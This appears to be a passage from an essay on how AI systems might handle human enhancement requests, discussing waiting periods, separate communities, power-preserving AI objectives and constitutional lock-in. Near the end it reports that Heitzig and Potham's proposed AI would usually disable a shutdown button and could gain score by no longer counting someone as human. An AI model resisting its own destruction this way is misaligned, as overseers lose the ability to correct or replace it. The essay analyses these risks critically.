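Pressure to match enhanced colleagues can leave all mathematicians worse off. Suppose Joan and a rival are equally good candidates for a post worth 10 points, so each can expect 5. The implant subtracts 3 points for risk and lost interests, and it guarantees the post over a rival without one. Joan's average results are as follows.

| | Rival has no implant | Rival has an implant |
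|---|---|---|
| Joan has no implant | 5 | 0 |
| Joan has an implant | 7 | 2 |

Joan gains 2 points by getting the implant whatever her rival does, and the same is true for her rival. So both get one and end up with 2 points each, when they would have had 5 each if neither had. Both consented, but a rule against the implant would have left them better off.

The result changes if the implant is also good for its owner outside the contest. If enjoying and understanding mathematics is worth another 4 points, two people with implants get 6 each, which is more than they had before. A rival who hates the idea is still worse off, because she must choose between an implant she doesn't want and a poor chance of the post. The objection is stronger when more of the benefit comes from beating other people. That share is small for good health at 140, although people who kept their jobs until 130 would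 leave fewer openings for the young. It is almost zero for the lunar body, unless Joan wants one of a few jobs on the Moon.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem among ice hockey players, who played without helmets although many would have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Such a rule has the support of the people it binds, and it covers only the game. Mathematicians could agree on separate prizes for people with and without implants, as sports have weight classes. Joan would keep her implant, and an AI could check that competitors entered the right category.

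### Waiting periods and reversible trials

A waiting period is the simplest design that gives both sides something. Joan makes her request, the AI tells her what it knows about the risks, and the operation goes ahead if she still wants it three months later. Surgeons could also add a switch to the implant and let her live with it for a month before she commits to it.

The hard part of a trial is deciding whether Joan should judge it with the implant on or off. While it is on, she will probably want to keep it, because she now loves mathematics. The surgeons could then switch it off for another month and ask her again. She would remember both months, and if the implant had merely made her content to have it, it would no longer be affecting her answer. This isn't neutral, because it gives the final decision to Joan without the implant. But that is the Joan who asked for the change, and the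 arrangement protects her against a manufacturer that designs its product to be impossible to give up.

Trials work less well for Joan's other requests. She can't try out being 140, and from a few months on the Moon in her present body she would learn more about living there than about having the new body.

Waiting also hurts some people much more than others. Three months mean little to Joan at 40, but an 85-year-old who wants the lifespan treatment has roughly a one in ten chance of dying during a year's delay. If the AI could extend the wait whenever it had doubts, the delay could become a ban that nobody had voted for. The waiting period therefore needs a fixed end, and people need somewhere to appeal if the AI asks for more time.

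### Growing in small steps

Yudkowsky's "Fun Theory" essays, on what would make a future worth living in, favour gradual growth over sudden transformation. One reason is that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so changing one may upset the rest. Gradual change also allows for what Blackford calls stocktakes and decision points, when people can look at what has happened and decide whether to continue.

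Joan's implant could start weak and raise her mathematical ability by 5% at a time. At each stage, she and her doctors would check how she was sleeping, whether she still saw her friends and whether she wanted a further increase. The lifespan treatment would be easy to stage, since she could renew it every ten years. The lunar body would be harder, because a heart halfway between the Earth and lunar designs might work poorly in both places.

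Small steps can add up to a change that nobody would have approved at the start. Fifty increases of 5% would multiply Joan's ability by more than eleven, and an AI that compared each stage only with the one before could approve all fifty. Comparing every stage with Joan at 40 instead would give her younger self a veto over the rest of her life. Steps can also be too small. At 1% a year, her ability would take 70 years to double, which a transhumanist would reasonably call a refusal.

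Yudkowsky's summary of the essays, *31 Laws of Fun*, raises the further problem of living with a constant supply of dangerous temptations. The danger grows with lifespan, since someone who resisted a ruinous offer on 9,999 days out of 10,000 would still have about a 98% chance of giving in at least once over 110 years. Yudkowsky suggests that dangerous options need "correspondingly difficult locks", but allows that once people can harm themselves without outside help, stopping them may be too much interference.

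For Joan, the lock might be a demanding course on how the implant works and what has gone wrong for other patients. She could pass it if she was serious, but it would stop her from buying the implant on impulse after a bad day. However, a lock can also keep out people it should let through. A test of mathematical understanding, for example, would exclude many of the people who would gain most from an implant that improved it.

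### Separate communities

People who disagree about human nature could also live apart. As Blackford recounts, the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted in 1929 that humanity might split, with one part perfecting ordinary human life and the other trying to go beyond it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gives a political version, which he calls a framework for utopia. People may found communities with almost any rules, however strict, as long as nobody has to join and members may leave.

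An AI that served the framework would only stop communities from attacking one another or imprisoning their members. One town could ban implants and celebrate retirement at 65, and its people would die at about 80. Joan could move to another that offered all three of her changes. Conservatives could together preserve the life they value, which they can't do if each person decides alone. Neither side could settle the matter for everyone, so a conservative who thinks that radical enhancement wrongs humanity as a whole would still object.

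The arrangement depends on how easily people can leave. Joan's neighbour may be free to go but have no money, no friends elsewhere and a mother who needs her. Some enhancements would make leaving harder. After a few years in her lunar body, Joan might find Earth's gravity unbearable, so she would have few places to go if the lunar settlement became tyrannical. Members of such a settlement need stronger protection than residents of a town they can easily leave.

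Children complicate the framework because they don't choose the community they grow up in. Nozick accepted that they must somehow learn about the alternatives. But a community might do more than keep quiet about the alternatives. It could edit its children's genes so that they could never want to leave, and then none of them would, even if they were free to go.

Communities would also compete, and if people with implants designed better medicines and machines, an unmodified town might become poor or depend on its neighbours for nearly everything. The AI could protect the town from invasion, but to protect its way of life, it might also have to supply what the town could no longer provide for itself.

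### Protecting the power to choose

The designs so far are rules that an AI would enforce. Another approach is to make people's power to choose the AI's goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that doesn't try to learn what each person wants. It tries to keep people able to achieve whatever they might come to want. A later version, which Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive partly from axioms, defines the power of a person $h$ in situation $s$ as

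$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The sum runs over all the goals $g$ that the person might have. $C_h^{g}(s)$ is her chance of achieving goal $g$ if she pursues it, reduced if success would take a long time. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, Joan has 3 bits of power if she can achieve any one of eight goals for certain, but only 1 bit if each attempt has a 50% chance of success.

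If we count only the choice of body, Joan has 1 bit of power while she can choose either one for certain. She would have none if the AI ruled out the lunar body, so this AI has a reason not to rule it out. She would also have none after an irreversible operation, but she would keep her 1 bit after a reversible one. An AI that protects options will therefore prefer reversible changes, and may try to postpone or even forbid irreversible ones.

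Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to ask for confirmation before an irreversible step but eventually to obey, because Joan would have no real choice if her orders never took effect. In their model, the AI commits itself beforehand to acting after a certain number of confirmations. Suppose Joan gives the wrong answer by mistake 10% of the time, and each step of delay makes success worth 1% less. If the AI acts on her first order, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.96, and asking twice gives a very slightly lower figure than asking once, so the AI asks once. If each step of delay reduced the value of success by only 0.01%, it would ask three times.

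The commitment is important because an AI without it, looking only at how many options Joan had today, might find a reason each day to wait. Confirmation, like asking Joan the same question on several days, catches only slips, not a sincere choice that she regrets a year later.

Heitzig and Potham also say this AI would give people the means to harm themselves only if it believed they almost certainly wouldn't use them that way. Harm here means a later loss of power, so the AI wouldn't object to Joan's implant merely because it was unusual, but it would object if the implant left her unable to carry out her plans.

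### Joan's options and her neighbour's

To serve more than one person, the AI has to combine their power into a single score:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The number ξ sets how much extra weight the AI gives to people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1, and Joan and her neighbour can each achieve any one of eight goals. The implant would raise Joan's total to 32 goals but reduce her neighbour's, because the two compete for jobs. If the neighbour could still achieve five goals, the score would rise and the AI would help Joan. If the neighbour could achieve only four, the score would fall and the AI would decline. The objective thus allows Joan's gain to reduce her neighbour's power, within limits.

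It is much stricter about a person's last choice. With ξ at 1, if one person loses her only choice between two options, no gain to one other person who also started with two can make up for it. With ξ at 10, gains to 1,023 such people would not be enough. A conservative community could rely on this to protect members who wanted only to stay as they were, if the AI counted staying the same as a goal. Otherwise, the AI might consider only that longer lives let people achieve more, and press the treatment on everyone.

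A personal assistant that cared only about its user would have no such limits. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a small grid where a user and a bystander were each trying to reach places. They trained it to increase the user's influence over where she ended up. Compared with a reference assistant, it reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. This simulation is not evidence about brain implants, but the same mechanism could apply to them. An assistant that won Joan every advantage might close off her neighbour's options without anyone intending it.

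Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, an AI's score rises if it stops counting someone as human, a weakness that matters particularly for enhancement. Each person on the AI's list adds a positive amount to the sum, which lowers the score. If Joan and her neighbour have eight options each, the score is 2 bits. If the AI stops counting Joan because her new body doesn't fit its concept of a human, the score rises to 3 bits, although nobody has gained anything. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their objective will raise questions about who counts as human. Designers would need a rule that people can't drop off the list by changing themselves.

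The AI might also be hard to replace. Heitzig and Potham expect it to leave a pause button working in most cases but usually to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. If people later decided the AI was treating enhanced people badly, they might be able to pause it but not get rid of it.

The experimental evidence is still limited. In all five training runs of the 2025 test, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that one simulated human could pass, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This is encouraging, but the test did not involve a human asking the robot to change her. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the design and for tests with real people.

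### Rules that people can revise

An AI doesn't need a permanent view of enhancement if its permanent goal is to apply whatever rules people have most recently agreed on. Suppose voters adopt a ten-year ban on lunar bodies. The AI enforces the ban for ten years, then stops unless voters renew it. Even if the AI protects its own goal from change, it has no reason to extend the ban, because its goal includes following the expiry date. The list of human features designers have chosen to preserve, fully or in part, could come up for review in the same way.

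In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. The essay on practical steps, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), cautions that its proposals are brief and have not been deeply vetted. Still, expiry dates seem well suited to limits on enhancement, because the first patients will provide evidence that nobody has now. A ban on lunar bodies that made sense before anyone had one might seem either mistaken or justified after a thousand people had lived in them for ten years.

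People can revise only rules that they understand. The discussion around *Free to Optimize*, another of the Fun Theory essays, includes a proposal that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month. The proposal is strict, but if an AI enforced a million exceptions about bone density and brain tissue, voters would depend on the AI to explain what they were voting on. It could then influence the result just by how it summarised the rules.

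This design permits whatever the current rules permit, so it guarantees Joan nothing. A majority could renew the ban every ten years until she died. To protect her, the framework would need a few rights that a simple majority couldn't remove, including the rights of people who had already changed. But each of these rights would make the system harder to revise, and both sides will want their own principle protected.

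### How permission and prohibition could both become permanent

People could also lose the power to revise the rules. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant government could use artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, to make a constitution last indefinitely. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, and would give it control of the police and the army. It would keep copies of the AI in several places in case someone destroyed one. To keep the AI's interpretation from drifting, the government would occasionally reload the original version and check the current one against it. If the constitution forbade changes to the human body, people born centuries later would still be bound by that ban.

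The government wouldn't have to intend this from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years and use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then another forty. He calls the point where this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". A temporary ban on enhancement could become permanent in the same way if the people who enforced it also controlled its review.

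Allowing an enhancement could have equally lasting effects. Death has always removed powerful people and made room for others with different values. MacAskill gives the example of Stalin, who might have ruled forever if he could have uploaded his mind and filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Technologies that let people redesign their minds could also make beliefs permanent. A religious zealot might choose never to doubt again, and parents might choose their children's values so precisely that the next generation could not rebel.

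Even Joan's modest lifespan treatment could shift power if many people had it. Suppose half of every generation lived to 150 and the other half to 80, and everyone voted from the age of 18. The long-lived would eventually make up about 68% of voters. They could outvote the others on pensions, retirement and whether to keep the treatment legal, even if nobody had planned this shift in power.

A body altered for life on the Moon raises the same issue. MacAskill suggests that if territory in space proves much easier to defend than to attack, the first settlers might keep it indefinitely. If only people with altered bodies could live comfortably on the Moon, deciding who may have such a body would also mean deciding who gets the Moon.

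One response is to restrict changes that prevent further change. All three of Joan's requests would pass if surgeons could remove the implant and her new body left her mind free to change. The rule would block the zealot's permanent certainty and a conservative community's plan to engineer its children so that they could never want an enhancement. It would treat the two sides alike, though it would disappoint anyone who wanted to make a good trait, such as kindness, impossible to lose. The rule would have to last a long time to be useful, so it needs a procedure for correcting it.

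MacAskill hopes society will first reach what he calls viatopia, a condition in which people can guide themselves towards a very good future without having decided what it looks like. He thinks it would probably have a low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views and many possible futures still open. A cautious AI might take this as a reason to delay all radical enhancement until people had thought about it for longer. Joan would lose some years of a life she wants if the AI delayed the implant and the lunar body. Delaying the lifespan treatment could do much more harm. At Bostrom's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 550 million people would die during a ten-year pause, many from age-related causes. Lifting the ban afterwards would not help any of those whom the treatment would have saved.
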